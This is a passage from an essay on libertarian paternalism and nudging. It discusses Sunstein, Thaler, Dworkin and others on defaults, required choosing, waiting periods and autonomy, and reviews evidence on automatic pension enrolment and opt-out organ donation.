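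Sunstein thought that governments should rarely use direct coercion and should usually avoid interfering with people's choices, and he wanted rights, including political liberty, to constrain whatever they did. His preferred examples are mostly mild. Subsidising good programmes adds an option, and Dworkin leaves subsidies out of his account of paternalism because they don't interfere with anyone's liberty. Limits on addictive drugs need a stronger defence because they do interfere with liberty.

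### How less choice can mean more autonomy

Dworkin finds in Mill the beginnings of an answer to the apparent contradiction in promoting autonomy by taking options away. Mill otherwise rejected paternalism for competent adults, but he held that the law should refuse to enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. He wrote, "It is not freedom to be allowed to alienate his freedom." He reasoned that people should be free to decide for themselves because their choices show what is desirable or at least endurable to them, and that a man who sells himself gives up all his later choices.

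Dworkin thinks that part of this argument fails. The slave's later obedience is not evidence of what he wants, but the law blocks the original sale, which the man chose freely and may have been right to think in his interest. The remaining reason to block the sale is to protect his ability to choose later. From this Dworkin derives the narrow principle that paternalism is justified only when it preserves a wider range of freedom for the person concerned. He thinks the principle fits Mill because *On Liberty* contains two arguments. The first is the utilitarian argument that people usually know their own interests best, so interference tends to do more harm than good. This supports only a presumption against paternalism, which evidence might overturn. The second is that choosing is valuable for its own sake, as part of being an independent person. This is a stronger argument against interference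 in general, but it allows interference that protects the power to choose.

Dworkin adds a test of consent. People know they are sometimes irrational, so it would be prudent for them to let the state restrain them in defined circumstances, as a kind of insurance. The clearest cases are decisions that are dangerous, far-reaching and irreversible, particularly those that damage a person's ability to reason afterwards.

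Addictive drugs seem to fit this principle well, but Dworkin saw that if heroin were cheap and easy to obtain, an addict's ordinary plans might not suffer very much, so some of the loss of freedom may come from the prohibition. A tobacco smoker loses little freedom except the freedom to stop easily. The principle therefore justifies much less than a general policy against bad habits. It justifies even less in broadcasting, since watching a poor comedy does not take away anyone's power to choose. Mill's argument suits broadcasting better. He conceded that people may be bad judges of things that would improve them, because "the uncultivated cannot be competent judges of cultivation". That is a reason to make sure people come across such things, but not to take away what they like now.

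Dworkin would also put a heavy burden of proof on the authorities and require them to use the least restrictive measure that works, even if it costs more, because lawmakers are also prone to ignorance and ill will. He cited the history of American drug laws.

When a restriction aims to change what people want, it becomes harder to check whether it worked. Dworkin describes parental paternalism as a wager that the child will later recognise that the parent was right. Adults whose preferences have been successfully reshaped will also tend to approve of the change, but indoctrination can produce the same approval. Elster's condition offers some help. An ex-smoker who can buy cigarettes in any shop and doesn't want them has a preference that holds up when the option returns. If people want what the government wanted for them only while nothing else is on sale, the government has produced another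 adaptive preference.

### Public reasoning and the outvoted

Sunstein's view leaves the government to judge which preferences are autonomous. Sen and Nussbaum share his suspicion of existing preferences, but they think governments should be concerned with capabilities. Capabilities are what people are actually able to do and be, such as being well nourished or taking part in public life.

Nussbaum lists central capabilities and holds that governments should secure a basic level of each for every citizen, then let people decide whether to use them. A woman who has had schooling and can legally take a job may still choose to stay at home, and the government need not decide whether her preference is adaptive. Nussbaum makes exceptions, chiefly for children, who should have to attend school whatever they or their parents want. But her approach may not change the adaptive preferences that started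 the discussion. If women in a village have learned that voting is for men, a right to vote may change little until something also changes how they think of themselves.

Sen declines to give a fixed list of capabilities. He defines them in terms of the lives that people "have reason to value", and relies on public reasoning to identify those lives, meaning open discussion in which people hear criticism from outside their own circle and may change their minds. *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?*, a critical reply to Sunstein, reads Sunstein as giving deliberation much the same central place as Sen does, as a means to both individual autonomy and a richer conception of welfare.

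The economist Robert Sugden objected in 2006 that the phrase "reason to value" separates what a person wants from what the person has reason to want, and that somebody has to decide which is which. If this is decided through public reasoning, a collective judgement overrides the individual's own desires in the name of that individual's freedom. Sugden prefers to value people's opportunity to get whatever they might turn out to want.

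Sen's reply, *Reason, Freedom and Well-being* (2006), rejects this reading. For Sen, the reasoning that matters is what people do when they examine their own values, and discussion helps them do it without transferring the decision to anyone else. This is a good answer when discussion only leads people to think again, but a weaker one when it leads to a law. If discussion persuades 60 percent of voters to restrict a drug, the restriction also binds the other 40 percent, who heard the same arguments and still want the drug.

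Defenders of such laws sometimes compare them to self-binding. Odysseus ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged for release, so they were following his wishes when they refused to untie him. Voters who back a restriction on themselves are in a similar position, but those who voted against it gave no such order. Dworkin can reply that they consented to a system of government in which representatives may protect citizens' interests in limited ways. That consent is weak, especially for people who regularly lose such votes. A subsidy is easier to justify to them than a ban, because they can ignore the subsidised programme and pay only a little tax towards it.

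Deliberation can also go wrong because the same society shaped both the citizens who deliberate and the preferences they examine. A majority may therefore vote for the customs that limited some citizens. Those who lose the vote may suspect that the winners weren't deliberating. Sunstein admits that it is hard to test whether an environmental law came from real discussion or from lobbying by a well-organised group that had learned to talk about the public good.

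The economists Martin Binder and Leonhard Lades have tried to keep the concern for autonomy while relying less on collective judgement. Under what they call autonomy-enhancing paternalism, a planner would use research on subjective well-being, such as surveys of life satisfaction, to learn what makes people better off. The planner could then use only interventions that respect people's ability to make decisions through critical reflection. A reminder that prompts someone to think would presumably meet this condition more easily than a default that works because people don't think about it. Binder and Lades also consider effects over time, since an intervention can strengthen or weaken the errors it is meant to offset and can affect how people learn what they like.

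That attention to learning improves on a test that looks at one choice at a time. The surveys are less reassuring, because people who have adjusted to a poor life may report that they are satisfied with it, just as Sen's widows reported good health because they had adjusted to bad health. A planner can learn from subjective well-being research that commuting makes people miserable, but the research is least reliable for the people whose preferences worried Elster and Sen.

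### From choice architecture to preference architecture

Libertarian paternalists could set all this aside if their policies changed only people's choices and not their ends, but *Libertarian Paternalism and the Problem of Preference Architecture* (Kniess 2021) argues that the policies change ends too. Walking past the salad bar once won't stop anyone from liking burgers. But if a law makes the new cafeteria layout permanent and some people never eat in any other kind, over the years the layout is likely to affect what they like as well as what they take. Defaults can have similar effects. Employees may read a pension default as advice or as a sign of what most people do, and some will try it and find that they like it.

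Kniess uses this against one of the main arguments for nudging. Sunstein holds that governments should promote welfare as people themselves see it, and that some influence on their choices is inevitable, so it may as well be helpful. But influence on preferences is just as inevitable. If inevitability supports steering people's choices for their own good, it also supports steering their ends, which paternalists about means promise not to do. If it doesn't, libertarian paternalists lose what Kniess considers their most original argument.

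Sunstein has discussed a case of this kind, a government label that shows a car's fuel economy but not its speed or design. He grants that the label may affect what buyers value in a car, but thinks any paternalism about ends is modest and that one shouldn't be "too fussy or clever" about it. Kniess asks what "modest" could mean. If it means the ends are unimportant, the government is deciding which of people's ends matter. If it means the effect is weak, that fits badly with a programme that is attractive because people respond strongly to how options are presented.

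Sarah Conly offers a better defence, arguing that deeply held ends don't depend on how a question is phrased. A conservative Christian won't change her view of abortion because a survey words it differently. Kniess accepts this for laboratory experiments but replies that schools, marriage law and working conditions do shape deep ends over a lifetime. That is surely true, but few nudges resemble a school system. His argument is much stronger against lasting policies that reach people young than against a letter reminding a 50-year-old about a pension.

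Part of the case for nudging also survives this argument. The colleague who mentions the matching payments to A can justify doing so without claiming that influence is inevitable. Kniess undermines the step from "some influence is unavoidable" to "this influence is justified". For policies that do shape preferences, he proposes that planners follow robust preferences only if they are compatible with fair institutions and if promoting them won't reduce people's future share of primary goods. Where preferences are malleable, planners should promote primary goods directly. For example, if custom had given most people in a society a taste for an unhealthy diet, the government should not nudge someone who strays from that diet back towards it, even if that person would be grateful. When primary goods conflict, as health and wealth often do, Kniess leaves the priorities to democratic deliberation,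 which again raises the problem of the outvoted minority.

Libertarian paternalism kept only part of Sunstein's earlier argument. Sunstein and Thaler start from the claim that people's preferences are often "ill-formed" and that default rules, wording and starting points will influence their choices whatever a planner does. This is close to what Sunstein had said about laws and rights in 1991, though the example is now a cafeteria rather than the legal system. Libertarian paternalism left out his claim that injustice can discredit a preference and give the government a reason to act. Sunstein had concluded in 1991 that "subjective welfarism, even as a political conception, is unsupportable". By 2014 he was writing that governments should respect people's ends, although Kniess notes that he has since allowed that planners must sometimes make independent judgements about welfare.

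The change made the programme easier to accept, because people who disagree about justice can agree that employees forget to fill in forms. It also narrowed what a planner looks for. Anderson (2009), in *Autonomy Gaps as Social Pathology*, credits Thaler and Sunstein with seeing that society constructs the situations in which people choose, but faults them for undervaluing autonomy and overlooking how society forms the people who choose. A cleaner on a low wage, for example, may save nothing because she has never expected to be able to retire. Automatic enrolment may help her, but it treats her as someone who has put off a decision. Sunstein's 1991 standard would have required the government to ask why she expected so little, and whether wages or pension law should change as a result.

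## Steering without blocking choice, from defaults to penalties

One argument for automatic enrolment applies whatever the cleaner's reason for saving nothing. If she returns no form, her employer must still either pay her all her wages or put some into a pension, and its choice will affect how much she saves. Sunstein and Thaler write that "no law of nature" sets her contribution at zero until she asks for more. They conclude that some steering is unavoidable. They also defend stronger measures that a planner could easily do without, such as waiting periods and compulsory terms, and they call many of these libertarian too.

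### The cafeteria director's options

Suppose the director of a cafeteria notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could decide the order in four ways:

1. She could put first whatever she thinks would make the customers best off, all things considered.
2. She could choose at random.
3. She could put first whatever she thinks would make them as obese as possible.
4. She could give them what she thinks they would choose on their own.

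Sunstein and Thaler ask whether anyone would advocate arranging a cafeteria's dishes in a random order or a fattening one. Nobody would defend the fattening order, but a random one isn't absurd. Several US states rotate the order of candidates' names on ballots, because the name at the top tends to gain votes and officials shouldn't decide who gets them. A director who thinks that what adults eat is none of her business could rotate the dishes for the same reason.

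Many antipaternalists would rather give cafeteria customers what they would choose on their own. Thaler and Sunstein leave this option out of their shorter paper, which makes their own proposal easier to defend. In their longer paper, they reply that if the order of the dishes changes what people take, there is no separate fact about what people would take on their own, because the dishes always come in some order.

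This reply has limits, as those who make it recognise. Someone who can't stand fish won't take it wherever it is placed, and a cafeteria with competitors will lose its customers if it serves healthy food that tastes terrible. If most people take coffee wherever it is placed, the director has learned something about their preferences and can act on it. But telling her to follow customers' preferences doesn't help her decide when they will take the apple or the cake depending on which they reach first.

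### What antipaternalists are supposed to get wrong

Sunstein and Thaler trace resistance to paternalism to one assumption and two misconceptions. The assumption is that almost all people, almost all of the time, choose what is best for them, or at least choose better than anyone else would for them. If people's interests were whatever they chose, this would be true by definition and therefore uninformative. Under any other definition of interests, researchers can test the assumption, and it is false.

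In one test, Shlomo Benartzi and Thaler asked employees to bring in a statement from their retirement savings plan, then showed them the retirement incomes they could expect from three unlabeled portfolios. One was the employee's own, and the others matched the average and median choices of their colleagues. On average, employees rated the average portfolio as highly as their own and the median one clearly higher. Only 20 percent preferred their own to the median. Employees had evidently gained little from choosing for themselves, though the portfolio they preferred came from their colleagues' choices rather than a planner's.

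The economist Joel Waldfogel found, however, that people value the things they buy for themselves more than the gifts they receive. Sunstein and Thaler accept this and reply that people doing ordinary shopping are especially well placed to know what they like. So the assumption that people choose better for themselves than others would is false as a generalisation about all choices, but this doesn't show that a planner would usually choose better, and Sunstein and Thaler don't claim that it does.

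The two misconceptions are that paternalism always involves coercion and that planners have workable alternatives to it. Whether paternalism always involves coercion is mostly a matter of definition. The claim that planners have no workable alternative is more substantial, and much of the evidence for it comes from law.

### Defaults in the law

Contracts leave many things out, so the law has to supply default rules. If an employment contract doesn't mention dismissal, the default may let the employer dismiss the worker for any reason or only for a good one. Whichever side dislikes the rule has to bargain to change it.

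Car insurance in two neighbouring American states provided an accidental experiment. New Jersey's standard policy had a fairly low premium and limited the right to sue after an accident, but drivers could pay more for the full right. Pennsylvania's standard policy cost more and included the full right, which drivers could give up for a lower premium. About 20 percent of New Jersey drivers bought the full right to sue, while 75 percent of Pennsylvania drivers kept it.

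If drivers in both states had firm preferences and found it easy to switch, similar proportions should have ended up with the right to sue. Other differences between the states might explain the gap, but Sunstein and Thaler report the same result in controlled experiments, where people valued the right to sue much more highly when it came with the standard policy.

As with the factory and its neighbours, asking people what a right is worth to them doesn't help. In one study, law students who imagined that state law gave them two weeks' holiday said they would give up a median of $6,000 in salary for two more. Others, who imagined that the law gave them the extra two weeks unless they agreed to waive them, wanted a median of $13,000 to give them up.

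Replacing defaults with information doesn't remove the influence either. Benartzi and Thaler asked members of a pension plan to divide their money between a share fund and a bond fund. Those who saw yearly returns put about 40 percent into shares, while those who saw thirty-year returns put in 90 percent, although the researchers had calculated the thirty-year returns from the yearly ones. An employer who wants only to state the facts still has to decide which returns to show.

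Advice given in person has the same problem, since an adviser has to put some consideration last. Lichtenberg (2016), in *For Your Own Good*, retells a case from the legal scholar William Simon, who early in his career defended Mrs Jones, a housekeeper charged with leaving the scene of a minor traffic accident. The prosecution had offered a plea deal, and Simon went through the reasons for accepting it, then the reasons against, and finished by saying that it "wouldn't be total justice". She was ready to refuse. A more experienced colleague then went over the same considerations but left the disadvantages of a trial until last, and she accepted. The colleague also said slightly more about the remote possibility of jail, so the order may not fully explain her change of mind.

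### Influence and its purpose

These cases support the claim that planners can't avoid influencing choices. In a 2015 version quoted by Kniess, Sunstein describes government as "nudging even if it does not want to". In their 2003 article, Sunstein and Thaler make the stronger claim that paternalism itself is inevitable, because they count as a kind of paternalism any "intervention that affects what people choose", whether or not it aims at people's good.

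Qizilbash and others therefore deny that paternalism is inevitable. A legislature could have chosen New Jersey's default without considering what suited drivers, perhaps to reduce lawsuits, just as the cafeteria manager could arrange the food by drawing lots.

Every way of ordering a cafeteria line influences diners, so influence alone is no objection to putting fruit first. To show that the diners' welfare should decide the order, Sunstein and Thaler need a further premise, that a planner who has to influence people anyway should do it for their good. This is easy to accept in a school cafeteria, but harder where the planner knows little about the people concerned or where they haven't asked her to look after them. In those cases she might do better to draw lots or let them vote.

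The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch go further and argue that the planner's intention can itself be a problem. As Lichtenberg reports, they think that someone who deliberately shapes a choice imposes their will on the chooser, while an accidental layout does not. They would put cards with nutritional information next to the dishes rather than arrange the dishes by healthiness. Lichtenberg replies that the dishes must have an order anyway. She also doubts that putting the healthy food first goes against the diners' will, since the same person wants both the cake in front of her and a long, healthy life, and many diners would probably welcome the arrangement if asked.

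Lichtenberg is right that the cards leave the order in place. Once the director has noticed its effect, leaving the desserts at the front is no longer an accident either. But instead of using the effect for the diners' good, she can try to even it out, as the states do with their ballots. Planners who can spread an influence evenly can avoid paternalism this way. It does little for an employer with a pension plan, because each worker who returns no form is either in the plan or out of it, and deciding by lot would only give different workers different nudges.

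### Making people choose

An employer who doesn't want to pick a pension default could refuse to finish hiring anyone until they tick yes or no. Sunstein and Thaler call this required active choosing. It removes most of the need for a default. A website can stop an applicant who skips the question, but Lichtenberg notes that some people will leave both boxes blank on a paper form. Somebody also still has to write the list of options.

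Requiring people to choose can show how much a default was affecting their choices. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. (Donation benefits others, so steering people towards it isn't paternalistic, but defaults affect it in the same way.) When people had to opt in, 42 percent agreed to donate. When they had to opt out, 82 percent remained donors, and when they had to answer yes or no, 79 percent said yes. So most of the people who didn't opt in had probably not decided against donating. But the online answers weren't binding, and more people might have refused on a real form.

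The main objection to required choice is that some people would rather not choose. Sunstein (2017) notes in *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism* that they may lack information, fear making a mistake, be too busy, find a subject such as end-of-life care painful, or not want to be responsible for the result. Suppose a new employee believes he would choose a pension badly and wants a specialist to choose one for him. Mill's argument that people know their own situation best applies to this decision as much as to any other. If the employer makes him choose anyway because it thinks choosing is good for him, it is overriding his judgement for his own sake.

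That is paternalism only if the employer has that reason. An employer might instead ask because it doesn't know what its staff want. In an April 2003 draft of their article, Sunstein and Thaler called the policy "coerced choosing" and conceded that, in a sense, planners who coerce choice are "not paternalistic at all". The published version omits the concession, but it was correct about planners who only want to find out what people prefer. A planner who requires a choice can therefore avoid paternalism, but still influences people by making them decide something they would have left alone.

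There can also be good paternalistic reasons to require people to choose. Learning about pensions takes an afternoon now, but the benefits come decades later, so present bias may lead someone to keep avoiding the decision when choosing would serve them better. Sunstein accepts that this can happen but sees no general reason to think that people err more often in declining to choose than in choosing. He suggests that, because people tend to be overconfident, those who decline may be especially likely to be right.

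Sunstein's compromise is "simplified active choosing", in which the planner asks everybody but accepts "use the default" as an answer. In *Choosing Not to Choose*, Sunstein (2014) counts this as libertarian and compulsory choosing as non-libertarian. He thinks the choice between a default and active choosing depends largely on how burdensome the decision is and how much harm mistakes do. In *Active Choosing or Default Rules*, Sunstein (2014) concludes that a default is better for complex and unfamiliar matters, and active choosing for matters that people understand well and in which their situations differ.

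Pension investment looks like a case for a default. When Sweden let workers invest 2.5 percent of the payroll tax in individual accounts, it offered 456 funds and ran a large publicity campaign urging people to choose their own. Most did, and the fund that attracted the most money held mainly technology shares, which had just risen sharply. Sunstein and Thaler doubt that forcing the rest to choose would have helped. Under simplified active choosing, Sweden would still need a good default, so its planners would face the cafeteria director's problem again. But the people who got the default would have asked for it, unlike a customer who takes the first dish in the line.

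### From defaults to bans

Sunstein and Thaler rank their instruments roughly by how hard each makes it for people to get their own way. The mildest is what they call minimal paternalism, where a planner sets a default or starting point to influence people, who can depart from it with little or no effort or expense. Examples are automatic enrolment and a legal presumption that workers have a right to holidays, if employer and worker can agree otherwise in a line of the contract. Sunstein and Thaler describe this form as inevitable.

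The next step is to require people to choose. Courts sometimes encourage explicit choice in contract disputes by filling a gap in a contract with a term that is bad for the party who could most easily have made the matter clear, which gives such parties a reason to spell things out next time. A state could go further and require everyone who applies for a driving licence to say whether they want to donate their organs.

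Procedural constraints leave the decision to the individual but control how they make it. Under the US Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects older workers, a retiring worker may give up the right to sue under the Act, for example in exchange for money, but the waiver must be "knowing and voluntary". As Sunstein and Thaler described the law in 2003, the waiver must refer specifically to rights under the Act, and the employer must advise the worker in writing to consult a lawyer. The worker must have at least 21 days to consider the agreement and at least 7 days after signing to revoke it.

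These rules don't depend on whether the planner thinks the worker should sign. Sunstein and Thaler justify them by features of the situation that make a poor decision likely, such as unfamiliarity or a risk of acting on impulse. For a planner worried about imposing ends on people, this is an advantage over a default, which has to favour one answer.

Cooling-off periods work in a similar way. In 1972 the US Federal Trade Commission required door-to-door sellers to tell buyers in writing that they could cancel within three days. Sunstein and Thaler say that such periods make most sense when people rarely make the decision, and so lack experience, and are likely to be emotional when they make it. Buying an expensive vacuum cleaner from a persuasive door-to-door seller may well meet both conditions.

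Divorce also meets both conditions, and some states make couples wait. Sunstein and Thaler cite six months in California before a divorce becomes final and ninety days in Connecticut before a court may proceed. Unlike the right to cancel a vacuum cleaner purchase, which a confident buyer can ignore, these waits apply even to spouses who are sure. The two conditions help a planner find decisions that people are likely to regret, but they don't account for the burden of delay on people who won't regret them. That burden may be heavy for somebody leaving a violent marriage.

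A planner who imposes substantive constraints lets people reject the default only on terms that the planner sets. American employers can usually dismiss workers for any reason or none. The Model Employment Termination Act, a draft law for states to adopt, would protect workers from dismissal without good cause. The employer and worker could agree to waive this protection, but only if the employer promised to pay one month's salary for every year of employment if it dismissed the worker for anything other than poor performance.

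Under the Fair Labor Standards Act, covered workers may work more than forty hours a week only at one and a half times their normal pay, so someone on $20 an hour must get $30 for the forty-first. Sunstein and Thaler measure the loss of liberty by the gap between the legal terms and those the parties would have agreed themselves. If this worker would gladly have worked the extra hour for $24, and her employer would have paid no more than that, the gap is $6 and she doesn't work the hour. They think legal limits on terms, like procedural requirements, must be justified by people's errors or lack of self-control. The overtime premium may not need that justification. As Dworkin argued, workers who want a shorter week may need a law to get it, even if none of them is making a mistake.

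At the far end, a planner who thinks that people who reject the default are almost always wrong may make opting out burdensome enough to stop nearly all of them. Laws requiring motorcycle helmets are an example. The April draft lists this approach as a fifth category, while the published article discusses it under the heading "A thin line", because Sunstein and Thaler see no sharp break between a heavy burden on opting out and a ban. They write that "penalties are always prices", in the sense that a rider can go without a helmet and pay the fine, and an employer and a worker can agree on less than the minimum wage and risk the penalty.

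### The price of opting out

Few laws make an act impossible, so Sunstein and Thaler treat the burden of exercising choice as a continuum. In their example, a seat belt law with a large, enforced fine is not libertarian, but the law approaches libertarianism as the expected fine approaches zero. The expected fine is the amount of the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. A $500 fine with a one in ten chance of getting caught comes to $50 a trip, while a $50 fine with a one in a thousand chance comes to only 5 cents.

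Placing defaults and penalties on one continuum ignores the difference between a price and a punishment. A driver who pays a parking fine has broken the law, unlike one who pays a parking meter. Many people obey a law because it is the law, whatever the chance of getting caught, and for them even an unenforced ban removes the option. The continuum therefore describes only the choices of people who treat a fine as a fee.

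The later definition of a nudge deals with this by requiring that it ban nothing as well as being "cheap to avoid". A seat-belt law is therefore not a nudge, however small the fine. Measures that ban nothing but take time or trouble to avoid are harder to classify, because it is unclear how much trouble is too much. Sunstein and Thaler suggest that the director could move the desserts to another part of the room, so that diners have to get up for them after the meal, and that an employer could make anyone who wants to leave the pension plan wait first and talk to an adviser. They admit that some committed libertarians might be uncomfortable with waiting periods and separate cafeteria lines. But they count as libertarian both a paternalist who stresses liberty, and would make opting out almost effortless, and one who is more confident about people's welfare and would impose real burdens on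 those who opt out.

The effort of choosing otherwise also depends on the person. Fetching dessert takes most diners half a minute, but a diner on crutches may go without. An office worker can see the pension adviser between meetings, while a cleaner on the night shift may have to give up some sleep. If the cleaner was enrolled automatically at 3 percent of her $20,000 salary and needs that $600 for rent, she has a better reason to leave the plan than most of her colleagues and a harder time doing it. To decide whether leaving is easy enough, a planner would have to look at the people who most need to leave and compare the trouble of leaving with what they lose by staying.

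The time needed to fill in a form is a poor guide to how much the form deters people. When a change in tax law allowed employees to pay for parking out of untaxed income, the University of Chicago switched its staff to the new arrangement unless they objected. Parking cost up to $1,200 a year, so at a tax rate of 30 percent the switch saved an employee up to $360. Sunstein and Thaler suspect that if the university had instead required a form to get this saving, many of the faculty, probably including the two of them, would never have returned it. A few minutes of paperwork would then have had the effect of a penalty of up to $360 a year.

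Whether the form is that much of a burden depends on why people stay with defaults. Sunstein and Thaler suggest that people may put off the form, forget it, or take the default as advice. People may also come to value what the default gives them, as the sellers valued their mugs, or have no clear preference to act on. Sunstein and Thaler say their argument that influence is unavoidable does not depend much on which explanation is right.

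Whether a default leaves people free depends largely on why they stay with it. If they take it as advice, they can leave easily but don't want to, so the planner mainly has to make sure the advice is good. If they have no clear preference, the default overrides nothing. But if they want to leave and never get round to it, the right to opt out protects them much less than it seems to, and a reminder or a deadline might restore some of that protection. Sunstein and Thaler report that automatic enrolment had its largest effects on women and African Americans, and they speculate that these groups may be less confident or less experienced in judging savings plans. If that is right, many of them took the default as advice, and an easier form would not have changed their choice.

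Sunstein and Thaler also argue that an easy way to opt out greatly reduces the risk of mild paternalism leading to harsher kinds. This protection lasts only while opting out stays easy, and no clear point separates easy from hard. An employer could begin with a one-page form, add a compulsory meeting the next year and a month's wait the year after, and call the plan libertarian throughout. A fixed limit, such as a rule that leaving must never take more than one form and one day, would restrain that employer better than a general promise to keep exit easy.

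## How much nudges change behaviour and who gains

The more strongly a default influences people, the less an easy opt-out protects them. In a 2001 study, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea measured this influence at a large American company that had started to enrol new staff in its pension plan automatically, at 3 percent of pay. Among people hired before the change, who had to sign up, 49 percent took part in the plan, compared with 86 percent of those hired after it.

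Automatic enrolment had a less impressive effect on the amounts members saved. Very few members had picked a 3 percent contribution rate and the plan's standard investment when they had to choose, but the vast majority of those enrolled automatically kept both. Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) quotes Madrian and Shea's warning that, in their simulations, total savings under the default could within a few years fall below those in a plan that made people decide. For example, if five of ten employees would have signed up at 7 percent of pay, but nine accept a 3 percent default, participation rises from 50 to 90 percent while average saving across all ten falls from 3.5 to 2.7 percent of pay.

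Thaler and the economist Shlomo Benartzi designed a plan to raise the amounts, described in *Save More Tomorrow* (2004). Employees commit in advance to put part of their future pay rises into their pension. Because the sacrifice starts later, present bias does not deter them, and because contributions go up only when pay does, nobody sees their take-home pay fall. If an employee earning $40,000 gets a 3 percent rise and moves from saving 3 percent to saving 5, her contributions go from $1,200 to $2,060, and she still has $340 more to spend before tax. At the first firm to try the plan, 78 percent of those offered it joined, and 80 percent of them were still in it at the fourth pay rise. The average saving rate of those who joined went from 3.5 to 13.6 percent in 40 months. But they had all chosen to join, so these figures are weak evidence of what the plan would do for people who hadn't.

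Employers later made rising contributions a default as well, an arrangement called auto-escalation. Benartzi and two colleagues reported in 2013 that acceptance rose from about 25 to about 85 percent when employees had to opt out. US law now requires most new 401(k) plans, the usual workplace pension in American companies, to include automatic enrolment and auto-escalation.

High participation doesn't show that the participants are better off. Someone who joins a pension plan has less to spend now, and gains only if the later income is worth more to her than what she gives up. There is some evidence that many people would think it is. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, a review by economists who did much of this research, describes a 2001 survey at a large US employer. Sixty-eight percent of employees felt that they saved too little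 and 24 percent planned to save more soon, but only 3 percent did. A default that raises saving therefore helps many people do what they say they want. But it also affects some of the other 32 percent, and people may say they should save more without being willing to spend less. Neither participation rate, 49 or 86 percent, is by itself the share of employees who really wanted to join.

### What automatic saving adds over a career

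The early studies also measured saving over too short a period, and only among people who stayed in the job. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, auto-escalation or both, for new staff only, between 2005 and 2011. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Several of them had written the earlier studies that found larger effects.

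The researchers followed contributions for up to five years and calculated what each person would have in the plan on leaving the job. Each month the balance grows by a factor of 1.05^(1/12), or 5 percent a year, and then increases by c(1 + mv)/12. The variable c is the share of pay that the employee contributes, m is what the employer adds per dollar, and v is the fraction of the employer's money that has vested, meaning the employee has the right to keep it, by the time she leaves. The researchers then subtracted what people typically withdraw when they change jobs. Finally, they calculated the constant contribution that would have produced the same balance with no employer money and no withdrawals.

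A new employee on $40,000 might accept a 3 percent default, which her employer matches in full. A study of her first year would show 6 percent of her pay going into her pension. If she leaves after two years and the match vests only after three, as it did at four of the nine firms, she keeps her own $2,400 but loses the employer's $2,400. If she then cashes out half of what she kept, which is not unusual for a small balance, she has $1,200 left, or 1.5 percent of her two years' pay, ignoring interest.

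Choi and colleagues estimate the effect of these steps as a percentage of income. The first column extrapolates from the first year and assumes that 85 percent of people accept auto-escalation.

| Change at the firm | Firms | First-year estimate | Full estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic enrolment alone | 4 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Auto-escalation added to automatic enrolment | 2 | about 2 | 0.2 |
| Both together | 3 | about 3.5 | 0.8 |
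| All nine | 9 | 2.6 | 0.6 |

The fall from 2.6 to 0.6 is a reduction of 77 percent. Part of it comes from withdrawals and unvested contributions, since people cashed out 42 percent of the money in their plans when they left their jobs. The rest comes from choices people made while still in the job. Employees who had to sign up for themselves raised their contributions faster than those who started on a default, which narrowed the gap between them. Many employees also declined auto-escalation. In a larger sample of 21 plans, 43 percent accepted the first automatic increase, 36 percent the second and 29 percent the third.

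After one firm in the sample introduced a 2 percent default contribution, the share of staff contributing to its pension plan rose by 72 percentage points, but average contributions, including the employer's, rose by only 1.6 percent of income. About a fifth of new staff had left before anyone could join. Another firm chose 5 percent, and the default made the least difference there, mainly because its staff already tended to save. The gap in contributions between those hired before and after the change shrank from 2.3 percent of income to 0.6 within a year, although more of the later group took part. Choi and colleagues infer that the default led some people to save less than they otherwise would have.

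The estimate of 0.6 percent of income could be too low. It comes from a small sample of nine firms, whose employees refused auto-escalation more often than those in plans run by Vanguard, a large investment company, where roughly 60 percent accept it. With Vanguard's acceptance rates, and on the optimistic assumption that none of the extra increases would have happened anyway, auto-escalation alone would add 0.9 percent of income and the two policies together would add 1.1 percent. For someone earning $40,000, even 0.6 percent is $240 a year, which at 5 percent interest grows to about $29,000 in forty years. That is a useful sum in retirement, but far less than one would expect from a jump from 49 to 86 percent.

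Fewer people also seem to stay at the default as the default contribution rate rises. In *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, Beshears, Guo and colleagues found that only 25 percent of employees had not opted out of that unusually high rate a year after joining the plan. In the United Kingdom, however, opt-outs did not rise significantly as the minimum default went from 2 to 5 to 8 percent of income. British workers who left also gave up a growing contribution from their employer, so staying was often in their financial interest. Inertia can clearly keep people at 3 percent who would have chosen 6, but it doesn't keep most employees at 12.

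Choi and colleagues measured wealth at retirement, so some of the money they count as lost may have helped people earlier. A worker who cashes out her pension while she looks for another job may need the money more then than at 70. This argument is weaker for balances under $1,000, which employers could pay out without asking the worker. The effects on debt are also mixed. In a study that Choi and colleagues cite, extra unsecured borrowing, such as credit card debt, offset about 20 percent of the pension savings that automatic enrolment created, but the people enrolled were less likely to get into financial distress. Someone who earns 5 percent on savings while borrowing on a credit card at 20 percent loses money on the combination, so an employer who judges automatic enrolment by pension balances alone will miss some of the people it harms.

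### Registered donors and transplants

Organ donation shows a similar gap between what people sign up to and what happens later. In Johnson and Goldstein's online experiment, making donation the default nearly doubled the number of willing donors. But a transplant also requires that the person die in circumstances that leave the organs usable, that a hospital recognise the potential donor, and in practice that the family not refuse. Donation helps patients who need a transplant, so the test "as judged by themselves" doesn't settle whether a default that favours it is a good one.

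Two studies of countries that switched to opt-out organ donation found no clear increase in deceased donors. The Max Planck Society's *Organ donation* reports on a study of Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales that found no increase after the switch. *Crowding out effects of opt out defaults*, which covers countries that switched between 2000 and 2023, reports a small average rise that was not statistically significant. Comparisons between countries show a much larger difference. According to *Approaching the Families of Potential Deceased Organ Donors*, 19 European countries with opt-out laws had 27.4 deceased donors per million people in 2017, against 12.1 in 11 countries where people had to opt in. These comparisons are a weaker test, because countries with opt-out laws may also have better transplant services or more favourable public attitudes.

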